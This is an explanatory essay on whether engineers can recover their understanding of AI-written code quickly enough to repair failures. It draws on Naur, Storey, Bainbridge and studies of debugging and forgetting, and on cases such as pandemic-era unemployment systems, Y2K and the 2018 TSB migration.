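# Can people relearn AI-written software fast enough to repair it when it fails?

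## What has to happen between a software failure and its repair

Software maintenance keeps a program in service after its first release by correcting faults, adapting the program to new demands and getting it running again when it fails. For most of the history of computing, a person had written nearly every line that maintainers worked on, even if that person had long since left. At several large software companies, much of the new code now comes from coding agents, which are AI systems that read, write, run and change code over many steps with little human input. Some of this code enters service before anyone at the company understands it. If it fails, people may have to learn how it works while the failure is still going on. Whether they can do so before the damage becomes irreversible depends on how a repair proceeds and how much of it requires understanding the program.

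### From the first alert to normal service

Suppose a small company runs the appointment website for forty clinics. Each patient request holds one of fifty database connections until it finishes. Three weeks ago a coding agent rewrote the cancellation code, and an engineer skimmed the change and approved it. The new code texts the patient to confirm the cancellation, then frees the appointment for others, then releases the connection. If the text-message provider returns an error, the code stops there and the connection stays occupied. Nobody has noticed, because every message has gone through so far. Engineers call this a latent defect, a fault that sits in running software until particular conditions trigger it.

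On a Monday morning, the messages start to fail. Each cancellation then ties up one connection permanently, and after the fiftieth, nobody can book at any of the forty clinics.

The first stage is detection. A monitor that loads the booking page once a minute gets no response and alerts the engineer on duty. This requires only that somebody has set up a monitor for the right page. It doesn't require system understanding, which lets a person explain why a program works as it does, predict the effect of a change and find the cause of a failure.

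Diagnosis requires understanding the software. The engineer sees bookings hang, although nobody has changed the booking code for months and the database is almost idle. She restarts the program, which releases all fifty database connections, and the website works until another fifty cancellations fail. She has restored the service, but she still does not know why it stopped. Repair means removing the cause, so she must first trace how a failed text message leads through a cancellation to a frozen booking page. Diagnosis time runs from when she notices the failure to when she knows its cause well enough to act on it.

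Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter in the company's handbook for the engineers who keep its services running, describes diagnosis as a loop. Engineers form a hypothesis from what they observe and what they know of the system's design, then test it against the system's recorded state or by making a controlled change. They repeat this until one cause remains. In a live service, they often have to settle for a probable cause, because the failure may need a rare combination of circumstances and nobody wants to bring the service down again to confirm the cause.

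The engineer then writes the fix, which can be wrong even if it is only one line long. In the example, the obvious change is to send the text message last, after the program has freed the appointment and released the connection. This would stop bookings from hanging, but it would break the clinics' requirement that no appointment go to a second patient until the first has received a confirmation. The clinics had insisted on this because patients who were unsure used to turn up anyway, a reason the code doesn't mention. An engineer who doesn't know it would fix the hang but introduce another fault. One who does would keep the order and add a line that releases the connection when a message fails.

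Testing requires some understanding of the system. Anyone can rerun the existing tests, and simulating a failed text message on a copy of the system takes little insight. But somebody must still think to check for double bookings, and Osmani (2026) points out in *Comprehension Debt* that engineers cannot write a test for behaviour that nobody thought to specify. Deployment, the installation of the corrected version on the live servers, is largely routine. So is the return to normal load, except that patients who have been unable to book all morning try again at once, and the engineers have to let them back gradually or the rush may disable the website again.

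### Recovery time against time available

Whether the repair comes soon enough is then a comparison of two durations:

t(detect) + t(diagnose) + t(fix) + t(deploy) < T

t(fix) covers both writing and testing, and t(deploy) runs until the service carries its normal load again. T is how long the failure can last before its damage spreads to other organisations or can't be undone. Both sides count from the start of the failure, so any time before someone notices it uses up part of T.

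If nobody understands the code, t(diagnose) and t(fix) grow, while detection and deployment take about as long as before. Most of the disagreement over AI-written code (code that an AI system generated, whether or not a person reviewed it before it entered service) is about how much they grow. The sum is also slightly optimistic, since it assumes that the engineers' first diagnosis is right. If it is wrong, they have to repeat every step except detection.

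Engineers can lengthen T, the time in which a repair is still worth having, before they repair anything. Google tells its engineers to resist the urge to look for the cause at the start of a major outage and instead to make the system work as well as it can under the circumstances, for example by sending traffic to servers that still function or by switching off parts of the service. If a bug is corrupting data beyond recovery, freezing the whole system may be better than letting it run.

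There is also a shorter route. In a rollback, engineers return the system to an earlier version that worked, and the condition becomes

t(detect) + t(rollback) < T

The appointment company could reinstall the version from a month ago without first diagnosing which later change caused the failure, then look for the cause with no patients waiting. Rollback has limits, for example when the newer version has already altered data. Where it works, though, it restores service without waiting for diagnosis, the step that takes longer when people don't understand the software.

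### Three kinds of knowledge

How long diagnosis takes depends on what the people doing it know. Knowing the system involves several kinds of knowledge, which a company can lose separately.

Engineers carry general debugging skill from job to job. It includes testing the likeliest cause first, asking what changed last, and bisection, in which the engineer checks whether the data are correct at the middle of a chain of components, then repeats the check on the half that contains the fault. In a chain of 64 components, six checks are enough, since 2⁶ = 64, provided that there is only one fault and she can tell correct data from incorrect at each point, which requires some knowledge of the system. Asking what changed last would have misled her at the appointment company, where the faulty code was three weeks old and the latest change was in an outside supplier's behaviour. Google's engineers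 say that investigating with general skill alone is possible but usually slower and less effective than knowing how the system should work. This is their judgement as experienced practitioners, and they don't measure how much slower it is.

The second kind is system understanding, and the code contains only part of it. A patient reader can work out from the code what a program will do with a given input, but usually can't tell why the designers chose this order of steps, what they tried and rejected, or which odd behaviour users have come to rely on. Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, follows Peter Naur's older account of a program as a theory in its developers' minds, and adds that the theory is usually scattered in fragments across many people. Documents may preserve some of the reasons.

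The remaining kind is knowledge of how the program runs in production (live service): which version is on each server, its settings, how much traffic it gets, and how the outside suppliers are behaving. This knowledge comes from logs, measurements and records of past deployments, since it can't be read from the code, and it exists only where somebody arranged to collect it. Good records can make up for some missing understanding of the system. Google's servers, for instance, display a sample of the requests they recently sent and received, so an engineer can see how one server communicates with others without consulting an architecture diagram.

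One of Google's own cases illustrates the three. A team reported that its application, which ran on Google's hosting service App Engine, had become nearly ten times slower, while its use of processor time had almost quadrupled. Using general skill and production records, the investigators ruled out the two usual causes but did not find the actual one. Traffic could not explain the problem because the only surge had been brief and the slowness went on for days. A recent change could not explain it either, because the last releases had finished days before the trouble began. The investigators passed the case to App Engine's developers, who also found nothing odd at first, until one of them noticed another measurement rising together with the delays.

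### How much code AI now writes

Of these, system understanding is the one that AI-written code puts in doubt, and the more such code there is, the more is at stake. Google and Anthropic both report that AI writes most of their new code. In April, Google's chief executive said in *Cloud Next '26* (Pichai, 2026) that 75% of the company's new code was "AI-generated and approved by engineers", up from 50% the previous autumn. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) gives 25% for 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, the company's Claude models had written more than 80% of the code that engineers merged into its codebase. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits.

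These numbers are self-reported and depend on what is counted. Anthropic's figure is the share of lines merged to production that the company can attribute to Claude. Its leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but they include scripts and experimental code. Before the May figure came out, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed an earlier claim of 90%. In October, Pichai called the 75% figure "meaningless" because, he said, AI now influences every part of the code that Google's engineers touch, as Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* reported. He preferred to cite the first four weeks with Argon, Google's newest Gemini model, in which code submissions rose by 30% and rollbacks fell by a third, according to Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'*. Fewer rollbacks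 are good news, but four weeks is a short time, and a latent defect causes no rollback until something triggers it.

The shares of AI-written code appear lower elsewhere, but those figures are older and may not hold for late 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Microsoft had put its share at about 30% in April 2025. It also reported on a study in *Science*, which found that AI had written about 29% of the Python functions from the United States that it examined on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code.

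In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, which is surely right. But the number of lines is a reasonable measure for maintenance, because someone may have to read them quickly to repair a failure.

Surveys suggest that engineers review most AI-written code but often don't fully understand it. Pichai's own phrase includes approval by engineers, and *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. In the same survey, 58% said that they grasp the intent of such code but not every detail, 11% said that they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests, and only 26% were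 very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. TechRadar's *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* reports another survey, in which 81% of teams admitted to merging AI-generated code that they did not fully understand. A seller of AI code review sponsored the first survey and a company that sells software testing published the second, so both had a commercial reason to find a problem. Neither result shows how many engineers would have admitted the same about a colleague's code ten years ago.

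Osmani uses "comprehension debt" for the gap that builds up in this way between what a system does and what its maintainers can explain. Storey calls it "cognitive debt". Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, may be an extreme case. Claude now writes roughly 90% of the program, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the company's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of it. That alone proves little, since hardly anyone has a complete mental model of a large human-written program either. It would be more troubling if no one could explain some part of the program, but the survey percentages do not measure how common such parts are.

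### What would count as collapse

The feared outcome is systemic collapse, meaning the loss of a service that many organisations depend on, where the loss spreads faster than anyone can restore the service and causes lasting harm outside the firm where it began. It might happen through a cascading failure, in which each part that stops working overloads or disables others.

Two well-known outages fall outside the definition. Anderson, Parker and Tan (2025), in *The Hidden Costs of Coding With Generative AI*, blame both on technical debt, the later cost of shortcuts taken during development. In 2022, problems with Southwest Airlines' crew-scheduling systems disrupted more than 16,900 flights and cost the airline over $750 million. This was a disaster for the company and its passengers, but other airlines kept flying. The 2024 outage at the security firm CrowdStrike came closer to meeting the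 definition because it disrupted health care around the world, but the affected organisations got their computers working again. Nobody has yet shown that any major outage became unrecoverable because AI wrote the code.

Forecasts fall into four groups. Some people expect AI-written code to be so poorly understood that diagnosing and fixing a failure will take longer than T, so repairs will come too late. Others think it is like any code that maintainers inherit from strangers, so repairs will take about as long as they always have. A third group thinks engineers can restore service without understanding the fault, so diagnosis need not be finished within T. A fourth expects AI systems to diagnose and repair the code themselves, quickly enough that repair time no longer depends on how fast people can understand it.

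## The view that lost understanding will make repairs too slow

People who predict that repairs will come too late rely on an argument about forty years older than coding agents. They think most of the understanding of a program is in the people who built it, so anyone working only from the code and its documents during a failure will be slow. They also think AI makes this worse, because a company can now have a working program that nobody has ever understood.

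### What the text of a program leaves out

Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that the main product of programming is the knowledge in programmers' heads, and that the program text and documentation are secondary. He called this knowledge a "theory", a term he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In Ryle's sense, someone who has a theory of an activity can carry it out and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

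A programmer who has the theory of a program can say which real-world matters each part of the code deals with, and which the program leaves out. She can explain why each part is the way it is. When someone asks for a change, she can see where it fits. Naur thought that no documentation, however long, could convey this last ability, because it depends on noticing that the new demand resembles something the program already does. He said people can't write down rules for recognising such resemblances, any more than they can for recognising faces or tunes.

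His main example is a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a computer. A team he calls group A had written a good one. Group B wanted a compiler for a slightly larger language on a different computer and decided to start from group A's. Under a contract, group A gave group B the annotated program text, long written discussions of the design and personal advice. In several major cases, group B still proposed additions that ignored features the compiler already had, which its documentation discussed at length. Group A saw at once that these additions would ruin the design and suggested simple solutions that used the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without help from group A. After about ten years, a member of group A learned that the original structure was still visible but that a mass of unrelated additions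 had made it ineffective.

Group B did get its compiler, and Naur does not report that the later additions stopped it from working, so the example is mainly about clumsy changes. His other case is closer to repair. A company sold a system of about 200,000 lines that monitored factory production. The programmers who installed it and found its faults had worked on it full time for several years, since its design. They diagnosed faults almost entirely from memory and the annotated program text, and couldn't think of any more documentation that would help them. Other programmers, who ran the system at particular sites, had the documentation and full guidance from the producer, but they regularly got stuck on problems that the first group solved easily. Naur gives no repair times for either group. Both cases come from his own experience or from people who told him about theirs.

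Naur held that a program is alive while a team that has its theory controls it, and that it dies when that team breaks up. A dead program may still run and produce useful results, and its death shows only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. He called re-establishing the theory from the documentation alone "strictly impossible", and preferred to discard the program text and let a new team solve the problem afresh. By this definition, code that an agent wrote and nobody studied was never alive. His advice to start again is of little use during an outage, when the engineers need the old program back within hours.

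### Understanding that a team shares

Naur describes programs as dying when the people who understand them leave. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes a team that lost its understanding of a system even though nobody had left. Storey argues that team members must together understand a system well enough to change it safely, and must know who understands what.

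Storey had encouraged the students in her entrepreneurship course to use AI so that they could put products in front of users quickly. By week seven or eight, one team could no longer make even simple changes without breaking something unexpected. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey questioned them, nobody could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the product were supposed to work together. They hadn't written the reasons down either. Storey told LeadDev (*AI coding creates two kinds of debt. You're only measuring one*, 2026) that on one of the teams a single student had supervised the AI and so appeared to know all the code. When asked for a change, this student admitted that every attempt broke something else.

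The case is worrying because the trouble came so early, when the product was only about two months old. But it is a teacher's account of one team, with no comparison team that wrote its code by hand, and Storey grants that the code may also have been messy. The case also didn't involve an urgent repair. The students couldn't extend their product, which is different from being unable to get it running again after a failure.

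Storey distinguishes what people no longer understand from what nobody recorded, such as goals, constraints and reasons. She calls the missing records "intent debt" and thinks they may be the harder loss to repair, because recovering a reason later is difficult and sometimes impossible. She also observes that current AI systems fill the gaps in vague instructions with something plausible. Someone who later wonders why the code does two things in a certain order may therefore be looking for a reason that never existed, and can't easily tell whether there was no reason or somebody forgot to write it down.

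Working programmers have made the link to outages more directly. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 sources, mostly articles by practitioners. One writer claims, using illustrative figures, that "a ten-minute fix when someone understood the system" becomes a four-hour investigation when no one does. If the failure can last only an hour, the slower repair comes three hours too late. In the most extreme version of this view, another writer warns of a "cognitive meltdown", in which nobody can work out how a system functions in any reasonable amount of time. Tavantzis and colleagues don't estimate how common these problems are, and they warn that people who blog about AI may be unusually keen on it or unusually hostile.

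Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, makes a similar claim about whole firms. He writes that firms that replace experienced staff with AI "may preserve throughput while losing recovery capacity", and that they will discover the loss only when something breaks. His paper combines existing research and has no new data on recovery.

### How understanding falls behind the code

*Epistemological Debt* (Ginac, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how lost understanding would slow repairs. Ginac is the chief AI officer of TalentGuard, which makes software for managing staff. The title is his term for comprehension debt, which he defines as the share of a system's behaviour that no maintainer can currently explain. If two maintainers each understand half of a system, the debt is zero when their halves don't overlap and 50% when they understand the same half.

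Ginac starts from the claim that engineers learn a system by working out changes to it themselves. The effect of handing this work to AI depends on what they already know about that particular system.

Someone who doesn't know the software never forms an understanding of it. He calls this "non-construction". It can happen to senior engineers too, since someone with twenty years' experience may have joined the project last month. He describes an engineer who gives an error report to an AI model and accepts a plausible patch. When the patch fails, the engineer returns with the new error and gets another patch, sometimes dozens of times. Each error is as hard to understand as the last, because nobody has learned how the failing part works.

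Someone who does know the system can fall behind without forgetting anything. Ginac calls this "divergence", and his example is an engineer who wrote the retry code of a payment service three years ago and still knows it better than anyone. The reply to a payment request sometimes gets lost, and the service has to resend the request without knowing whether the first attempt succeeded. To avoid charging the customer twice, the service labels each payment with an identifier called an idempotency key, and a check the engineer designed blocks any charge whose key has already been processed.

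Suppose a customer makes a $40 payment. In her version, the code creates a key once, before the first attempt. That attempt succeeds, but the reply gets lost. The retry uses the same key, so the check matches it to the first attempt and the customer pays only $40.

Over six months, AI-written changes rework the retry code. The engineer reviews and approves each one, and every test passes. One change moves where the code creates the key, so every attempt now gets a new one. The first attempt succeeds and its reply gets lost, as before. The retry arrives with a different key, so the check treats it as a new payment, and the customer pays $80. When complaints come in, the engineer goes straight to the check, because that is where duplicate charges would have come from in the system she built, but she finds it working as she intended.

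Ginac doesn't say how much time she loses, but it may not be much. Once she knows the check works, she can compare two charges for the same purchase, see that their keys differ and ask where the keys come from. Her old knowledge helps here, since a newcomer might not realise that the keys should match. The delay would be longer if AI had changed dozens of such details and her next few guesses were also out of date. Even a short delay matters, because customers are losing money while she looks in the wrong place.

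The example is an illustration, and Ginac says other causes, such as time pressure, could explain any single case like it. He proposes a test to distinguish outdated understanding from carelessness. Without AI tools, the same engineer diagnoses faults in code she worked out herself and in code that changed without her, and someone reminds her to verify her assumptions. If the reminder helps her do as well on the changed code as on her own, she was inattentive, but if she still does worse on the changed code, her understanding is out of date.

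### Why colleagues may not be able to pass it on

Newcomers can ordinarily learn a system from colleagues who understand it, but not once those colleagues have gone. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem in industrial plants, where operators supervise automatic controls and take over when these fail. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that people develop the knowledge needed to handle an unusual situation only by using it and getting feedback on whether it works, and that they remember little of it from a classroom. Many of the operators had once run the process by hand, and she reported a concern that automated plants were "riding on their skills, which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have".

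Bainbridge argued that skill alone doesn't make a quick takeover possible. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, whereas someone who has to take over at once acts on very little information. She wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that run their course in seconds. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process. For slower failures, well-practised manual responses might give operators more time. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to act.

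An operator has to control a physical process while it is running, but a software engineer can often stop a program, copy it and run the failing part again. The comparison with software therefore holds better for the loss of hands-on learning than for the difficulty of controlling a running process.

Ginac thinks that AI-written code removes managers' chance to plan a handover of skills. In the plants Bainbridge wrote about, they had that chance because the skilled generation was still at work while the next one trained. In a software company, newcomers and experienced engineers use the same coding agents at the same time. A newcomer would normally learn by working out changes alongside an experienced colleague, who would review the result, but now neither of them works out the changes. Pairing, review and length of service all look normal, but little understanding passes between the two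 engineers. He argues that sending every AI-written change to the experienced engineers for review doesn't solve this, because reviewing a change is different from working it out, and the extra load makes them less attentive.

He also thinks this means Naur's remedies no longer work, because the people a new team would consult are themselves falling behind, and a team that discards the code can have an agent regenerate it in minutes without learning anything. Storey is more hopeful about rewriting the code. She suggests that having an agent reimplement a feature, with different tests or new design elements, may help a team rebuild its understanding. Neither of them has tested this, and the result probably depends on how closely people examine the new version.

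How far the handover fails must also depend on how much code the experienced engineers still write themselves. Ginac leaves open whether his two mechanisms make each other worse, and he admits that he has better evidence for one than for the other. To support the claim that some people never form an understanding, he cites an experiment in which programmers learned an unfamiliar library with AI help. To support the claim that other people's understanding goes out of date, he has only a study in which experienced developers misjudged how AI affected their speed. He also discusses recent incidents at Amazon, but as an illustration, not as evidence.

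### A prediction that could fail

The framework can be tested by comparing organisations that are alike in system complexity, monitoring quality, staff turnover, experience of earlier incidents and severity of failures. Ginac predicts that those which rely more on AI to write changes will take longer to diagnose failures that fall outside any maintainer's current understanding. Ginac expects them to notice failures just as quickly, because that depends on monitoring, and to have no more defects. The maintainers' scores on comprehension tests taken without AI tools should account for the difference in diagnosis time.

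Ginac would be wrong if maintainers who rely heavily on AI understood their systems as well as others do, or if they understood them less well but diagnosed unfamiliar failures just as quickly. He would also be wrong if the difference in diagnosis time disappeared once researchers accounted for complexity, turnover and other factors. Ginac himself says that nobody has run the study.

Such a study would be hard to run. People learn about the code while repairing a fault, so researchers would have to test the maintainers before a failure or use the change history to reconstruct who had understood which code. Companies that have AI write most of their code probably also use AI to investigate failures, which could shorten diagnosis and hide the effect. Ginac's list of controls doesn't include this use of AI. Detection might also change. Bainbridge points out that automatic controls can mask a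 developing fault by compensating for it until the trend is out of control, and software that keeps retrying failed requests might do something similar.

Most importantly, Ginac predicts that repairs will be slower, but not by how much. If diagnosis takes 40 minutes instead of 30 and the failure can be tolerated for six hours, he is right, but the repair still arrives in time. Naur, Storey and Ginac all give reasons to expect slower repairs, but none of them estimates how long a failure can be tolerated, so they haven't shown that repairs will be too slow.

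### How much understanding a repair needs

Naur's claim about revival is weaker than it first sounds. He calls it "strictly impossible" to recover the first team's theory from documents alone, but a few lines later he advises attempting revival only in exceptional situations, because it is "at best costly" and may produce a different theory. A repairer can manage with a different theory if it is right about the fault. Naur also expected that entirely dead programs would rarely need reviving, since new programmers would nearly always have some of the original team's knowledge. Ginac's good reply is that no one may ever have had a theory of an AI-written change. But whoever instructed the agent at least knows what she asked for, which the code often doesn't record.

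The codepoetics essay *Holding A Theory* objects that the program itself passes on part of the theory, through traces that a reader can follow. It says language models are remarkably good at following these traces, although they have no theory of the program and tend to extend it in odd ways. Naur's compiler partly supports the objection, because its original structure was still visible in the program text after ten years of careless additions.

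Researchers have disagreed about whether programmers must understand a whole system before they can debug it. Starr and Storey (2026), in *Theory of Troubleshooting*, describe an early model by Katz and Anderson in which the programmer understands the system, tests it, finds the error and then fixes it. Gilmore objected that understanding grows during the search. In Starr and Storey's own definition of troubleshooting, the developer builds a mental model of what caused one unexpected behaviour, which is narrower than understanding the whole system. At the appointment company, that model would have covered the path from a failed text message to an occupied database connection, a small part of the program.

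An experiment suggests how much developers can do with such local understanding. Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues (2017), in *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?*, had twelve software professionals locate, explain and fix 27 real bugs. For each bug, the participants received a short report, the source code, the program and a test that failed because of the bug. According to Böhme and colleagues' *How Developers Debug Software*, the bugs came from two widely used search tools of about 17,000 lines each, and the work took about 27 hours per developer, or roughly an hour per bug for anyone who attempted all of them. Starr and Storey note in their summary that the participants gave essentially the same explanation of each error.

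This counts against the claim that people can't recover enough understanding from the text, but it is weaker evidence about a major outage. Naur's monitoring system was more than ten times as large as either search tool, and engineers in an outage may have no test that reproduces the failure. The participants also found four of the 27 bugs very difficult to diagnose, because nobody had documented certain flags, functions or data structures. Starr and Storey think the participants were struggling to infer what earlier programmers had intended, a difficulty Naur would have predicted.

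Averages are also a poor guide to the worst failures. Hirsch and Hofer (2021) surveyed 102 programmers about bugs they had recently fixed. Locating a bug was harder than reproducing or fixing it, as this view implies. Concurrency bugs, in which parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with each other, made up only 8.8% of the total but took longer to debug. A systemic collapse would need only one very slow repair, so a typical time of an hour is not very reassuring.

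Those who fear slow repairs can also argue that understanding a small part of the code may be enough to find a fault but not to fix it safely. The repairer at the appointment company could trace the fault within a small part of the code, but the reason for keeping the order of steps lay in the clinics' past experience. Storey's students had the same trouble on a larger scale, as each small change they made caused damage somewhere else. An engineer also doesn't know at the start of a failure which part of the system she will need to understand.

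A long search for a fault may slow down as developers tire. Starr and Storey interviewed 27 professional developers about troubleshooting and concluded that prolonged confusion wears out attention and working memory. Earlier research they cite found that tired people act in a less organised way and have more trouble picking out relevant information. The interviews relied on what developers remembered and didn't measure this decline. A company with enough engineers can also replace the tired ones, if the replacements understand the system too.

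Storey has also answered critics who blame the problem on a lack of ordinary engineering discipline and say that clear specifications, careful reviews and extensive tests would prevent it. She agrees in principle, but says that in practice AI has made it so easy to add to a program that even disciplined teams must deliberately slow down if their understanding is to keep up.

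## The view that AI-written code is like any other inherited code

Naur would have called much of the world's working software dead, because its authors have retired, changed jobs or forgotten what they did. Yet organisations still run it, and engineers have long repaired it when they had to, using the code, the logs and whatever documents survived. People who doubt that AI-written code brings a new danger point to this experience. If AI-written code is no harder to relearn than other inherited code, t(diagnose) will stay about the same.

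Some research treats AI-written code like any other unfamiliar code. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) defines one person's comprehension debt as understanding a system too poorly for the task at hand. People have always had this problem with systems new to them, colleagues' code and code whose details they have forgotten. They can now also have it with code they generated a few minutes ago.

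### Debt as a reasonable form of borrowing

In *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, Haldar, who has worked as a programmer and managed engineers at startups, defends some of this ignorance as useful. He thinks the word "debt" makes a normal trade-off sound like a failing. Families take out mortgages and businesses borrow to grow, which people in finance call leverage because it enlarges both gains and losses. A startup that doesn't yet know whether anyone wants its product may sensibly choose speed now and accept harder maintenance later. Haldar would ask such a company what risk it is taking on and whether it understands that risk.

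That question is hard to answer because a borrower normally knows how much he owes, while a company rarely knows how much of its software its maintainers can't explain. It also matters who bears the loss. If a startup's product fails for good, the founders and investors lose most of the money, but if a bank's or a benefits agency's software fails, much of the harm falls on people who never agreed to the risk. Anderson and colleagues use the same borrowing metaphor as a warning. They interviewed people who develop software in several industries and concluded that using AI-generated code is often like borrowing at a much higher interest rate, especially in an old system that already has hidden problems.

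Haldar also argues that abstraction is "a license to forget". Programmers don't read the machine instructions that a compiler produces from their code, and hardly anyone could hold the compiler, the operating system and the processor in mind while writing an app. They need to understand only the layer that matters for the decision they are making. Haldar thinks the code itself has already become a layer that people can ignore for some kinds of app, because they can keep the specification and have an agent regenerate the program. He accepts that in most cases they can't do this yet. He also worries about the present stage, in which agents are almost good enough and people have to watch for their rare mistakes, a job that Bainbridge showed people do badly.

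Programmers can safely forget how a compiler works because other people still know. The engineer at the appointment company doesn't need to understand how her database works, since its developers can repair it. Nobody outside the company knows the cancellation code, so if she and her colleagues don't understand it, they have no one to ask for help. Regenerating the code would help only if the specification mentioned the clinics' rule about confirmations.

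### How much developers remember of their own code

Any comparison between inherited code and code with a living author depends on how much that author still knows. Krüger, Wiemann and colleagues, in *Do You Remember This Source Code?* (2018), asked open-source developers to pick a file they had worked on and rate how well they still knew it, without looking at it first. They compared the ratings with each file's recorded history, using a forgetting curve from nineteenth-century psychology:

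R = e^(−t/s)

R is the share of familiarity that remains, t is the number of days since the last edit, and s is the strength of the memory. Among the 27 developers who had changed their file only once, the median s was 65. At that value, half of the familiarity is gone after about 45 days and three quarters after three months. Developers who had edited a file repeatedly, or had written more of it, rated their familiarity higher. The developers rated their own familiarity, and only 60 of the 722 people invited gave usable answers.

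Developers may know more about their systems than they think. In *What Developers (Care to) Recall*, Krüger and Hebig interviewed 17 developers about systems they had worked on, without letting them look at the code, and then checked the answers with them. The answers were 80% correct on average, and on the questions about code, the researchers found no significant link between accuracy and the time since the developer had last edited the file. The developers did well on what a file was for, which data it changed and how the system fitted together. They did worse on details such as which inputs a method needs, where average scores ranged from 55% to 75%. Most of the systems were small, with 11 of the 17 under 10,000 lines.

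These developers mostly remembered the knowledge they couldn't look up in the code and had forgotten the rest. Someone who inherits a program can therefore ask its author for that knowledge, even months later. Once the author is out of reach, the missing knowledge is the kind that people find hardest to recover. The 37 developers surveyed in *To Memorize or to Document* thought that teams should document every type of knowledge they were asked about, but most of the systems in Krüger and Hebig's interviews had no dedicated documentation.

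There is little research on forgetting. In *Investigating the Impact of Forgetting in Software Development* (2022), Ünal, Tüzün and colleagues knew of no controlled experiment on the subject and proposed to run one. *Breaks and Code Quality* (2023) set out to examine whether developers' code gets worse after a break from the work, which its authors believed nobody had tested.

Krüger and his co-authors also studied only people who already knew the code, so their results don't show how long newcomers take to learn it. The professionals in Böhme's experiment were newcomers, but they worked only on single faults in fairly small programs, a much smaller task than becoming productive in a large system. Krüger and Hebig suggest that new developers may need the most help with a system's architecture, since experienced colleagues know it from memory and may never have written it down.

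### What happened when old systems had to change

In the spring of 2020, the pandemic put millions of Americans out of work, and state unemployment offices received a record number of claims. Many offices relied on old software, some of it written in COBOL, a business programming language from about 1960. New Jersey publicly appealed for programmers who knew COBOL, but most of those who answered would still have been new to the state's own system.

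Kansas, whose system was designed around a 1970s mainframe, fell behind on claims during the surge and denied benefits to some people who qualified, according to Nextgov's *Tech woes and fraud top the list of unemployment system issues* (2021). Oregon was still replacing its 1990s systems, which worked "adequately" but were hard to maintain, when the pandemic arrived. An audit by the Labor Department's inspector general found that some states took weeks to start the new federal benefit programmes and pay people, according to Route Fifty's *Labor Department IG* (2021). States with modernised systems started sooner. In June 2021, over a year after the surge began, California's agency still had payment delays and technical glitches, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report chronicles missteps by state unemployment agencies* (2021).

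Replacing the old systems took even longer. GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed eight states in *Unemployment Insurance* (2023). Six had not finished modernising by February 2023. The systems they planned to replace were between 7 and about 50 years old, so software can become a burden within a decade.

None of this shows how long it takes to relearn old code. The states' trouble came more from too many claims and new rules they had to add in a hurry than from a hidden fault that someone had to find. The auditors also blamed staff shortages and unclear federal guidance, and nobody knows how much faster Kansas would have been with its original programmers. GAO puts the benefits paid in all states between April 2020 and September 2022 at about $878 billion, so the old systems did keep paying people, though often late. But someone who has lost their wages and has rent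 due may not be able to wait several weeks, so for many households T was shorter than the delay.

The year-2000 repairs are a better example of people relearning old code on a large scale. Programmers had stored years as two digits, so a program that calculated the age of someone born in 1960 would, in 2000, subtract 60 from 0 and get −60. Companies and governments worldwide had to find and correct such dates in old programs, many of them written by people who had long since left. Anderson and colleagues put the cost at hundreds of billions of dollars. The year 2000 began without a major collapse, although it is hard to say how much would have failed if nobody had done the work.

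The engineers knew years ahead what kind of fault to look for and when it would cause failures, an advantage they don't have in an outage. They could find the fault, correct it and test the result before anything failed, so most of the diagnosis was done before T began to run. Nobody knows when a latent defect in AI-written code will cause a failure, or what to look for until it does.

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, had to make its repairs during the failure. Over a weekend in April 2018, it moved its customers' data from a platform owned by Lloyds, its former parent, to a new one built by SABIS, the technology arm of TSB's Spanish owner, Sabadell. The data arrived intact, but online, mobile, telephone and branch services began to fail almost at once. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) attributes the technical problems mostly to configuration,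 capacity and coding. For example, the platform ran in two data centres at the same time, but SABIS had tested it in only one. Errors in how the two were configured caused customers' online sessions to fail.

Once the data had moved, TSB could hardly return to the Lloyds platform, so it had to repair the new one. Some faults in online and mobile banking were much better within three days, but others lasted far longer. Lunn (2019), in *TSB board “lacked common sense” before IT meltdown*, reports that up to 1.9 million customers were unable to bank online, some for several weeks. The bank didn't return to business as usual until December, about eight months after the move, according to Finextra's *TSB fined £48.6 million over operational resilience failures*, which puts the cost at £366 million. TSB had earlier judged that losing its most important suppliers' services for more than 24 hours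 would seriously affect its business. The services didn't stop completely, so that limit can't be compared directly with the eight months, but the bank clearly needed the repairs finished much sooner.

Gaps in TSB's knowledge of the platform may have slowed the recovery. Its staff had neither complete designs of the new infrastructure nor a full register of its components. In March 2018, an outside adviser warned that the lack of up-to-date designs could make TSB less effective at handling incidents. On 17 April, days before the move, TSB decided to accept the gap until after the move. The regulator also criticises rushed planning, weak testing and the failure to rehearse for a large incident, but does not estimate how much each of these delayed the recovery.

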